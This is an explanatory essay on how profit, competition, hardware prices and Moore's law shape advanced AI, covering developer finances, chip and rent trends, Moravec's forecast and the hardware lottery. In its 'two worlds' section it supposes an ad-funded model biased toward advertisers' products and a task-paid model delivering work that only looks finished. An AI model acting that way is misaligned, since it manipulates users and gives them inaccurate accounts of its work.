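# How economic incentives, profit and Moore's law shape the development of advanced AI

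## What it means to predict AI from its economics

Private companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), largely with investors' money, which they hope to earn back by selling what the systems do. Some forecasters conclude from this that costs, expected profit, competition and law together predict which AI systems companies will build and what those systems will be like. This economic argument differs from forecasts based on technical results, such as rising test scores, or on what developers say they intend.

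### From a customer's dollar to a chip

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that produce text, computer code or instructions to other software. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. A model stores what it has learned in a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the calculation that sets them. A computer runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the calculation that runs each time someone uses the finished model. Compute means the amount of calculation used in training or inference, or the stock of chips that supplies it.

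Training a model costs the same whether ten people or a hundred million use it, while the cost of inference grows with every use. To recover the cost of training, a developer therefore has to earn more from each use than the inference costs and attract enough uses.

Take a customer who paid one dollar to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in the second quarter of 2026. The company had $11.6 billion of revenue that quarter and $5.6 billion of compute costs, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, so about 48 cents of the dollar went on compute. Anthropic has mostly rented that compute from cloud providers such as Microsoft, which buy the chips, install them in data centers and lease out the capacity. Chips and other gear account for around 80% of what a data center costs, by Tully's figure. If the rent simply mirrored the provider's costs, some 38 cents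 would travel on to chip makers and other equipment suppliers. (The real share is probably lower, since the provider also pays for electricity and wants a profit.)

The share of revenue that goes to compute and infrastructure varies. Sacra, a research firm, puts third-quarter revenue at 1.72 times compute and infrastructure expense, which means the expense took about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. Neither figure measures only the cost of answering customers' requests, because part of the expense is an investment in later models.

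Companies tend to buy AI chips before there are customers to pay for their use, often because a developer has promised to rent them for years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the developer owes this rent whatever happens, even though its customers can leave at any time. Companies sign such contracts only because they expect a return.

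### The five premises

The economic argument needs five premises:

1. Advanced systems cost too much to build unless somebody expects a return.
2. Hardware prices limit what is affordable at a given date.
3. Among the affordable projects, developers choose by expected profit, within the law.
4. Competition removes developers who choose otherwise.
5. These forces keep operating as systems grow more capable.

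Costs and hardware prices constrain AI development by ruling options out. If a training run would cost $100 billion and nobody can raise that much, the run does not happen. Profit-seeking and competition select among the options that remain. Forecasters can use costs and hardware prices to give a date before which a system will not exist, but these are little help in predicting which of the affordable systems somebody will build. For that, forecasters have to consider profit-seeking and competition, which determine outcomes less strictly.

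The supply of compute limits how early a model can be trained. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, only became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and the short gap suggests that developers run close to the limit of what they can afford. But this is a single case chosen in hindsight, and nobody could have deduced from the 2020 date alone that the result would be a chatbot.

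The classic account of selection comes from the economist Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travelers will still be driving a day later without knowing anything about their reasons, because everyone on the other roads will have run out of fuel. Alchian argues that markets select firms in the same way, so that profitable firms survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their motives.

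This matters a great deal for AI, where several founders say they care about things other than money. On Alchian's account, the economic argument can still hold if they do, and even without a strict reading of premise 3. Alchian denied that "maximize profit" is usable advice under uncertainty, because every action has a range of possible outcomes. If one project has a higher average payoff and another has a smaller risk of ruin, there is no fact about which is "the maximum". The argument then has to rely mostly on competition.

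*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews half a century of attempts to prove that only profit-maximizing firms survive in markets, and finds mixed results. Selection operates only on behavior that some firm already exhibits. Alchian illustrated selection with thousands of travelers who choose roads at random when only one road has gasoline. With that many travelers, someone is likely to choose the right road, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so there may be no profit maximizer among them. The paper also reports a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a run of bad luck will bankrupt it sooner or later, and more cautious firms outlast it.

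The most relevant qualification for AI is that an inefficient firm funded by outside capital can last, as Blume and Easley note, as long as investors with mistaken beliefs keep funding it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised by Anthropic alone. A developer with that kind of backing can operate unprofitably for years, and during that time a forecaster would do better to study what investors believe than what customers pay for.

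Developers talk as if competition were decisive. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to do the research that produces the next AI. That fits premise 4 well, but a company raising money from the public has an incentive to describe its most ambitious project as necessary.

Premise 5 is the most contested. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, hold it in the strongest form. They argue that "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives" have already largely fixed the future course of civilization, and that people can only speed it up or delay it. As evidence, they say that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently, as when Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on different continents, both found the modern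 process for smelting aluminum in 1886. They also argue that bans fail when a technology has no substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many kept building or stockpiling nuclear weapons, which nothing else could replace.

Luke Drago, the co-founder of another AI start-up, replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can steer technology toward some developments and away from others. Kulveit objects that the Mechanize essay treats humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent, when the ability to coordinate could grow. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but answer that cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. That may well be true, but the theory's defenders would need to say beforehand which technologies have substitutes or slow payoffs. If they can decide this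 after a ban has held, no ban could count against the theory.

### Pace, kind and behavior

People use these premises to support three different conclusions, and it is possible to accept one and reject the others.

One prediction is about the pace of progress, or how capable the best systems will be at a given date, and it rests mainly on hardware prices and budgets. Another is about the kind of system companies build, such as agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software or machines) or tools that help a person do a job. This prediction has to rest on selection by profit, which Barnett and colleagues are confident favors agents that replace workers outright.

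The remaining conclusion is about how systems behave, including whether they tell users the truth, flatter them, or steer them toward a purchase. Barnett has argued separately that many forces besides developers' own values will shape the values of AI systems. A forecast of behavior needs two assumptions that the five premises don't supply. The first is that buyers can notice the behavior, since otherwise they can't reward it. The second is that developers can produce the behavior they want, since a company with a strong financial incentive to sell an honest model might still fail to train one for technical reasons.

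### What money can reveal in advance

The best-known obstacle to forecasting a new technology's effects is the dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, when a technology is easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that little is known early on because a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only once people have built it, scaled it up and made it part of social and economic life.

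In *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is Pointing* (2024), O'Reilly, Strauss, Mariana Mazzucato and Rufus Rock argue that nobody can foresee what a technology will be able to do, but that one class of risk is generally knowable in advance: the harm that arises when a company's most profitable way of using its AI conflicts with society's interests. The essay also appeared as *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*.

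O'Reilly and colleagues draw their evidence from an older generation of algorithms. Amazon's product search at first found good products at low prices. As growth slowed and the company needed wider margins, they write, it gave more and more of the top positions to paid advertisements, and users kept clicking there out of habit. The sponsored products that drew the most clicks were on average 17% more expensive, and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. They call this kind of gain economic rent, which is profit above what a competitive market would allow. A company can collect it because it controls something scarce, in this case access to a mass of customers.

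Amazon disputes the research and says that it overstates limited data. The company has a fair point about the essay's comparison of 9% growth in online sales with 20% growth in revenue from seller services. It says that independent sellers' sales, which contribute to the services figure, were growing faster than its own. Its reply is a weaker objection to the finding about clicks. Still, a pattern that researchers identified afterward at one retailer shows only that such harms have a recognizable cause, not that anyone could have predicted their size or timing.

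Collingridge's position is more compatible with O'Reilly and colleagues' approach than their summary of him suggests. They take him to mean that predicting a new technology's risks is "a fool's errand". Genus and Stirling stress that he mainly wanted societies to keep their options open and their technologies correctable. They also stress that he thought knowledge about a class of similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes, even when they lacked knowledge of the particular technology. An understanding of how advertising changed search engines and shops is knowledge of that kind. Whether AI models belong in the same class is still unclear, and depends on who ends up paying for them.

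### The same model in two worlds

Imagine two worlds that start with the same AI model, engineers, chips and laws. In one, customers pay the developer for each finished task, such as fixing software or completing a tax return. In the other, everyone uses the model for free and advertisers pay the developer for users' attention. Both developers keep retraining the model on records of how people use it. What would differ after five years?

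The two developers would probably soon budget different amounts for each request. A finished tax return might bring in fifty dollars, which pays for a lot of inference, so the developer in the task world can let the model work for an hour and check its own results. An advertisement next to an answer might bring in a few cents, so the developer in the advertising world has reason to make the model small, fast and cheap to run, and to reach as many people as possible. The first company would therefore tend to build an agent that works unattended, and the second a companion that people like to talk to.

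AI behavior might also diverge because companies measure different things. Long conversations cost a company money if it charges for tasks, but give it more ad space to sell if it relies on advertising. Customers who pay for a task ask for their money back when they find a mistake, whereas a user who gets a slightly worse dishwasher recommendation from an ad-funded AI may never find out.

The task world wouldn't necessarily produce honest AI. If customers can't check the work, a developer who gets paid when they accept it can profit from work that only looks finished. The drift in the advertising world isn't certain either. Users could leave for a rival, advertisers could insist on a product that people trust, and both models might keep most of the character they got from their shared training. It is harder to say which world would progress faster, because that depends on whether businesses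 or advertisers bring the developer more money.

### A prediction that can fail

Profit can explain almost any outcome afterwards, so such an explanation is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the outcome. Suppose the model in the advertising world turns out to be completely neutral. A believer in the economic argument can say that the company was protecting trust, a valuable asset. If the model had pushed products, the explanation would have been even easier. Profit can likewise explain most of what AI companies do, whether they give a model away to build market share or charge for it to bring in revenue, and whether they delay a release to protect the brand or hurry it to beat the competition.

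A prediction from economics therefore deserves credit only if it was specific, had a date and could have turned out wrong. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that old forecasts rarely meet this standard. He looked for the track record of predictions made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to mark right or wrong. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to judge, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

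He also wants AI forecasters to state how confident they are and to be measured against a baseline. Stated confidence matters because being right half the time is a good record for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. For the pace of progress, the obvious baseline is an extension of the past trend. If a forecaster who studies prices, budgets and competitors does no better than that, the economics has not improved the forecast. Survival is a poor substitute for a baseline, because luck alone can produce it. Alchian borrows a calculation about two million Parisians who pair off and toss coins all day, each pair playing until the early leader loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, with leaders who were ahead only by chance.

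By this standard, the essay by O'Reilly and colleagues makes an incomplete prediction. It gives a direction (worse service for users, more profit for the company) and a trigger (slowing growth and pressure from investors), but no date or size. The two worlds show how to add both. Each model would answer the same thousand requests for advice on what to buy, with the advertisements removed. Judges who don't know which model is which would score the answers for accuracy and for bias toward advertisers' products. Before the experiment begins, the forecaster would state how large a gap should appear by the fifth year and how confident they are. If the judges find no gap, the prediction about behavior has failed, even if both companies are making a lot of money.

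## Moore's law and the falling price of computation

The premise about hardware prices is the easiest of the economic argument's five premises to check, because records of the cost and speed of calculating machines go back to 1900. Forecasters can use these records to estimate fairly well how much computation a dollar will buy decades ahead, but the records are less useful for predicting what people will do with that computation.

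### Moore's law and Rock's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a short magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. The components are mostly transistors, the tiny switches used to build digital circuits. Moore treated how many to put on one chip as a question of cost. A chip with few components wastes money because it costs nearly as much to package and test as a fuller one. A chip with too many is also expensive, because it has more places for flaws and a single flaw can ruin it. The cost per component is lowest at some number in between. Moore estimated that this number was about 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

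In 1975 Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, lowered his forecast of how fast the number of components on a chip would grow. Some of the earlier growth had come from engineers removing wasted space between components, and there was little left to remove. He expected the number to double about every two years from around 1980, which is the version people now call Moore's law. The law also requires that the extra transistors cost little, because anyone can make a bigger chip for more money.

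This pace depends on competition between companies as well as on what physics allows. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) describes how the industry came to take the doubling for granted, so companies that fell behind lost business. He also recalls that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers warned that progress was about to stop, because the details on a chip had become barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Solutions had existed in research labs for years, and companies paid to turn them into production methods once the need arose.

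Newspapers printed similar warnings in 1996. Moravec dismissed them, predicting that a rich industry would solve its problem, and he was right, as chips kept improving for decades. But he also expected a new kind of component, which exploits quantum interference, to start taking over within about ten years, and that didn't happen.

Each new generation of chips needs new plants, and sales of the current generation pay for them. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an investor who helped finance Intel, is the observation that the cost of a chip plant doubles about every four years. Moore's law and Rock's law can both hold only as long as sales keep growing. If the cost of a plant doubles every four years and the price of a chip stays the same, a company has to sell twice as many chips every four years to keep that cost at the same share of its revenue. Chip makers have done this by finding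 new markets, first in personal computers, then in phones, and now in AI.

The cost of a chip plant has risen much more slowly than Rock's law implied. Plants cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s, and under Rock's law they would have cost about $128 billion by 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, said in 2024 that its first three plants in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each, which works out to one doubling roughly every six years. Even this slower rise has driven out most competitors. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still try.

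### Heat and the turn to parallel chips

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30% and lower its voltage by 30%, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each can switch about 40% faster, and each uses half as much power. A chip of the same size can therefore run faster without giving off more heat.

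This result, known as Dennard scaling, depends on lowering the voltage as transistors shrink. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. By about 2005, engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If V stays fixed, a 30% shrink with 40% faster switching leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so twice as many transistors give off twice as much heat. Chip makers therefore stopped pursuing faster switching. Desktop processors had gone from a few million cycles per second around 1980 to more than 3 billion by 2004, and their speed has not doubled since.

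The number of transistors kept growing, and manufacturers used the new ones to do more calculations in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the extreme case, with thousands of simple arithmetic units. A parallel chip is only useful for work that splits into many independent pieces, and a lot of ordinary software doesn't. Neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI, split very well because running one mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and the chip can calculate each entry in the result without waiting for the others. After 2005, computation therefore kept getting cheaper quickly for neural networks, but much more slowly for programs that have to take one step at a time.

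### Three trends with one name

People use "Moore's law" loosely for three quantities that change at very different rates: the number of transistors on a chip, the amount of calculation a dollar of hardware buys, and the price of getting a particular task done. The research institute Epoch AI tracks the price-performance of AI chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the cost of reaching a given test score changes.

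| Measure | Recent rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubling about every two years | Nvidia's top AI chips, 2016 to 2024 |
| Price-performance | Up about 49% a year | Epoch AI, chips sold 2023 to 2025 |
| Price of a fixed test score | Down 5 to 10 times a year | Gundlach and colleagues, 2024 to 2025 |

The transistor figure comes from comparing Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which has 15.3 billion transistors, with its Blackwell generation, which has 208 billion. But a Blackwell chip is two pieces of silicon joined together. Each doubling of the number of transistors per piece took nearly three years, so Nvidia kept up with Moore's law partly by using more silicon.

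Transistor counts also explain only a small part of the increase in performance. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, has about 200 times the peak performance of the P100, according to Epoch AI, with about 14 times as many transistors. Much of the rest came from circuits that only multiply tables of numbers, and from a several-fold increase in the electricity each chip uses. Programs that don't rely on this kind of multiplication would have gained far less.

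Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. This ratio has doubled every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% for annual growth. It grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most buyers were still getting Nvidia's H100 at only slightly lower prices. It then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

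For longer periods, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a historical rate of improvement of about 30% a year. The choice of rate matters a lot for long-range forecasts, because ten years at 30% gives a 14-fold improvement and ten years at 49% gives a 54-fold one. Part of the difference between the two rates probably comes from how analysts count low-precision arithmetic, which recent chips do very well. Both rates use the performance listed on a chip's specification sheet, which real programs seldom reach.

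Gundlach and colleagues measured what users pay to run AI models on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used (fragments of words, the unit in which developers bill) by the price per token. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year.

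Better hardware accounts for only a small part of this. To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attribute a factor of about 3 a year to algorithms. Multiplying this by roughly 1.5 for hardware gives about 4.5 a year. Thinner profit margins could explain much of the rest, which is consistent with the prices of closed models falling somewhat faster than those of open ones.

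The rate of decline varies widely around the average. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. The software data cover just 19 models, too few to rule out no decline. Other estimates are much higher. 龙, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, reports an interview in which Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says inference of equal quality gets about 60 times cheaper each year. Such estimates depend heavily on the level of quality the analyst holds fixed. The first model to reach a new level tends to be inefficient, so prices fall faster for recently reached levels than for older ones.

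The best available performance hasn't become cheaper. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running the tests on whatever models were current stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and write out much longer chains of reasoning. For some models, one run of the software test costs thousands of dollars. Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident that companies will soon offer today's abilities at a fraction of the price, but they can infer much less from the same price data about when a new ability will appear.

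### Why rents rose while chips improved

Many AI companies rent their chips, and rents rose in 2026 even though chips were improving quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, almost 40%. In May, Epoch AI put the year's increase in GPU rents at about 30%.

These rent increases are compatible with a 49% annual improvement in price-performance, which is calculated from purchase prices. Rents depend on how many working chips currently exist and how many people want them. The GB300 offers about 2.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H100, so H100 owners would have had to cut their rents if customers could have rented as many GB300s as they liked. But SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before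 August or September, and that half of the providers it asked for a modest number of H100s or similar chips had none left.

An H100 rented around the clock at $2.35 an hour brings in about $20,600 a year. A new one cost about $26,000 in 2025, so a year's rent could cover about 80% of the chip's price, not counting the cost of the rest of the server, the building and the electricity.

Demand grew mainly because people began to use agents, whose many steps take far more inference than a chatbot's answers. Meanwhile, contract prices for some types of memory rose to four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centers. Large AI developers renewed the leases on their old chips, which kept those chips off the market. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes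 of the shortage. SemiAnalysis expected rents to keep rising, arguing that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. The firm helps arrange rentals and sells price data, so it isn't a neutral observer.

The increase looks smaller over a longer period. A one-year H100 contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. H100 rents fell by almost half between early 2023 and late 2025, then recovered about half of that loss.

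Evidence from the end of 2026 is mixed. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the median posted price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the price of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips on offer also changed, so these figures don't track the price of a single product. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Its follow-up, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, reported brokers' accounts of start-ups quietly trying to get rid of capacity.

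The companies that publish price indexes disagreed. They saw at most a single dip after new export limits on serving Chinese customers, according to Сизов (2026) in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*. One index priced Nvidia's B200, another Blackwell chip, at $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier. The indexes are better evidence about the whole market, but brokers would probably notice a surplus first.

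*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the token prices developers charge their customers plunged during 2026 while GPU rents rose. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that the industry's costs increasingly exceed what it can charge. This conclusion doesn't follow from the two prices alone, because it also matters how many tokens a chip produces in an hour. If better software triples the output, a developer can pay 30% more rent, halve its prices and still be slightly better off.

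Purchase prices may start to rise as well. Narahari (2026), in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, relays press reports that Nvidia has told large customers to expect servers to cost 15% to 17% more from early 2027, again because of memory. An increase of 17% would cancel about five months of progress at Epoch AI's rate, which would be a setback for a company planning next year's budget but would barely change a forecast for 2040.

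### Moravec's forecast

Moravec tried to estimate from hardware prices alone when machines would match people. He measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

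Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, or one thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could use about a thirtieth of his brain's power on chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction, and Moravec could have explained a tenth or a hundredth just as easily.

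His account of AI's past is more persuasive. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because laboratories used the whole improvement in hardware to spend less per machine and equip more researchers. Early researchers had the largest computers of the day. As results disappointed and funding shrank, they moved to machines that cost a few million dollars, then to ones that cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 in the middle of that decade and $1,000 by 1990, each about as fast as the last. Once computers were so cheap that there was no reason to economize further, the power available to AI programs began to double every year, and it reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

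Chess programs were an exception to this freeze. A winning chess machine was worth millions of dollars in free advertising, so computer companies lent their best hardware to chess programmers. Oil exploration and intelligence gathering also had regular access to the largest machines because the return on investment was high.

In a comment on Moravec's essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's machine or the fastest one. If it depended on the fastest, he argued, the field could have advanced by giving a few people supercomputers and firing everyone else. Moravec replied that taking the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories and giving it to the other 1% would have gained about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as vision and speech,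 came from fields that researchers already considered short of computing power. Many researchers had avoided those fields and worked on problems where they thought knowledge was lacking instead. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both knowledge and computing power.

Moravec's forecast combined a price trend with a claim about economics. He estimated that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, and that their successors would pass it in about ten years. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use them to imitate a person. "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human," he asked, when millions of real humans were available for less? He thought building humanlike machines would pay only once they were cheaper than people, and he suggested a price of about $1,000 for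 the machine's brain. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

Muehlhauser complained that few old forecasts are precise enough to mark right or wrong, but Moravec's is. One hundred million MIPS is 100 trillion instructions per second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, can do about 105 trillion calculations per second at its peak. It went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. That is remarkably close for a forecast made 27 years earlier, though the comparison is generous because the card reaches this speed only on parallel arithmetic, and an ordinary processor would fall far short. Moravec's forecast for memory was much less accurate. He thought that computing on the scale of a brain would need 100 million megabytes and that buyers would keep memory in proportion to speed, but the card has about 32,000 megabytes, some 3,000 times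 less.

The economic claim failed because advanced AI arrived in data centers before anyone could run it on a $1,000 machine. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the largest data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Advanced AI also came first as software that reads and writes, whereas Moravec was thinking of robots and listed social interaction among the last human skills that machines would match.

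Moravec went wrong by comparing one machine with one human. A computer in a data center serves many people, because each person uses it for only a few minutes a day and a chip can work on many requests at once. The chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory to produce each token, but it can use the same read for dozens of customers. If a chip costs $30,000, each user needs it for ten minutes a day, and it handles 50 requests at a time, it could serve about 7,200 people at a hardware cost of about $4 each. Real systems need many chips for one model and spare capacity for busy hours, but sharing would still divide the cost among a very large number of people.

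The $1,000 threshold was too low even for a machine with one user. By Moravec's own criterion, the machine has to cost less than a human, and an employer may pay a human $50,000 a year. An H100 has roughly ten times the computing power Moravec assigned to the brain. In March 2026, renting one for an hour cost less than a third of the US federal hourly minimum wage.

He came close to seeing this when he predicted that big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the training, and that the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot. Developers now spread the cost of training this way, but he didn't apply the same reasoning to inference. His exceptions, chess and oil exploration, fit a better rule, which is that people put AI on the largest machines as soon as they expect it to pay. Since 2020 this has happened to AI as a whole. The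 compute used to train frontier models has grown about 5-fold a year, mostly because developers spend more.

### The hardware lottery

Falling prices also influence which methods researchers use. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and can beat a better idea that doesn't.

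Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out how to train them by the 1980s, but the processors of the time did one calculation after another and were too slow for networks of a useful size. Video games require a computer to do the same arithmetic for millions of points on a screen, so Nvidia and its competitors built GPUs to do this in parallel. They sold millions of them to gamers, whose purchases paid for the development of the hardware. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on two gaming cards, which had sold for about $500 each, and won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin.

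Designing a special chip for AI would have been a bad investment for most of the preceding decades. In his reply to Hanson, Moravec recalls that AI laboratories kept trying to build cheap special-purpose machines, and that each took about five years to get working. If ordinary computers double in speed every eighteen months, they become ten times faster in five years, so a special machine has to be more than ten times better than the ordinary computers available at the start of the project to be worthwhile. In 1992 Moravec tried to run his robot program on the Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS from it. His desktop computer already had 20. Special chips became a better investment after Dennard scaling ended, because ordinary processors no longer improved fast enough to overtake a special design before it was finished.

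The obvious objection to Hooker is that AI companies no longer depend on chips made for somebody else. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips grew from under $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and with so much money at stake, manufacturers design for AI first. Google and Amazon have developed their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium, and OpenAI has one called Jalapeño. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but this overstates Google's advantage, because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes a large profit margin.

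The objection is correct about who pays for the chips, but the lottery's effect may be stronger as a result. Companies design chips for the methods that already work, which makes those methods cheaper still and everything else relatively more expensive. Hooker discusses capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that Hinton helped to invent. Their calculations don't reduce neatly to the large multiplications that AI chips do well, so they ran slowly and few people pursued them. (Nobody can say whether this was a loss, because nobody has seen capsule networks on hardware made for them. The same problem affects most claims that a good idea lost the lottery.)

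Hardware also influences smaller design choices in today's models. Patel, in the interview that 龙 reports, says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek shaped its models to fit Nvidia's chips, and that these models run badly on TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs heavily, and Patel describes its models as denser, meaning that more of the model takes part in producing each token, which suits TPUs better. If he is right, a developer's chip supplier is a clue to how its next models will work. Chips take two or three years to design, so manufacturers' current plans already favor some model designs for the end of the decade. A completely different method could still win, but it would have to be good enough to make up for running on chips built for other methods.

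## How much can be spent on training and running AI

The compute used for frontier models has grown mostly because developers have spent more on it, so forecasting its growth requires forecasting how much money they can earn, raise or borrow.

### The compute identity

The compute a developer buys equals the money it spends multiplied by price-performance, the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to its actual 5-fold yearly growth since 2020.

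Logarithms turn this multiplication into a sum, so each factor's share of the growth can be calculated. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, that of 3.5 is 0.54, and that of 1.49 is 0.17. Cheaper chips therefore account for 0.17/0.70 of the growth, or about a quarter, and spending accounts for 0.54/0.70, or just over three quarters. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the estimates cover different periods. If the longer-run improvement of 30% a year is used instead of 49%, the share from cheaper chips falls to about a sixth.

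Training for longer raises spending just as using more chips does, since a developer that rents the same chips for twice as long pays twice as much. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, and the 5-fold increase that now takes one year would take four years.

Developers can also move chips to training from other uses, but they have few left to move. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on compute for inference. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers altogether, it could have increased its research and training compute by a factor of 1.7, which is about four months of growth at the usual rate.

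### From revenue to compute and back

Budgets have grown so fast partly because the models earn money. A better model brings in more revenue, which attracts investors, and companies spend the money from both on compute to build a still better model. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks this loop through the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026.

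According to You and Bye, revenue can grow because models improve or because more people adopt existing models. Growth from adoption usually fades after a few years, so the loop can continue only if each improvement opens up a new group of uses, as coding agents did around the end of 2025. They also calculate that if revenue kept tripling, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. This calculation, which they don't offer as a forecast, implies that either growth will slow within that time or AI will have transformed the economy.

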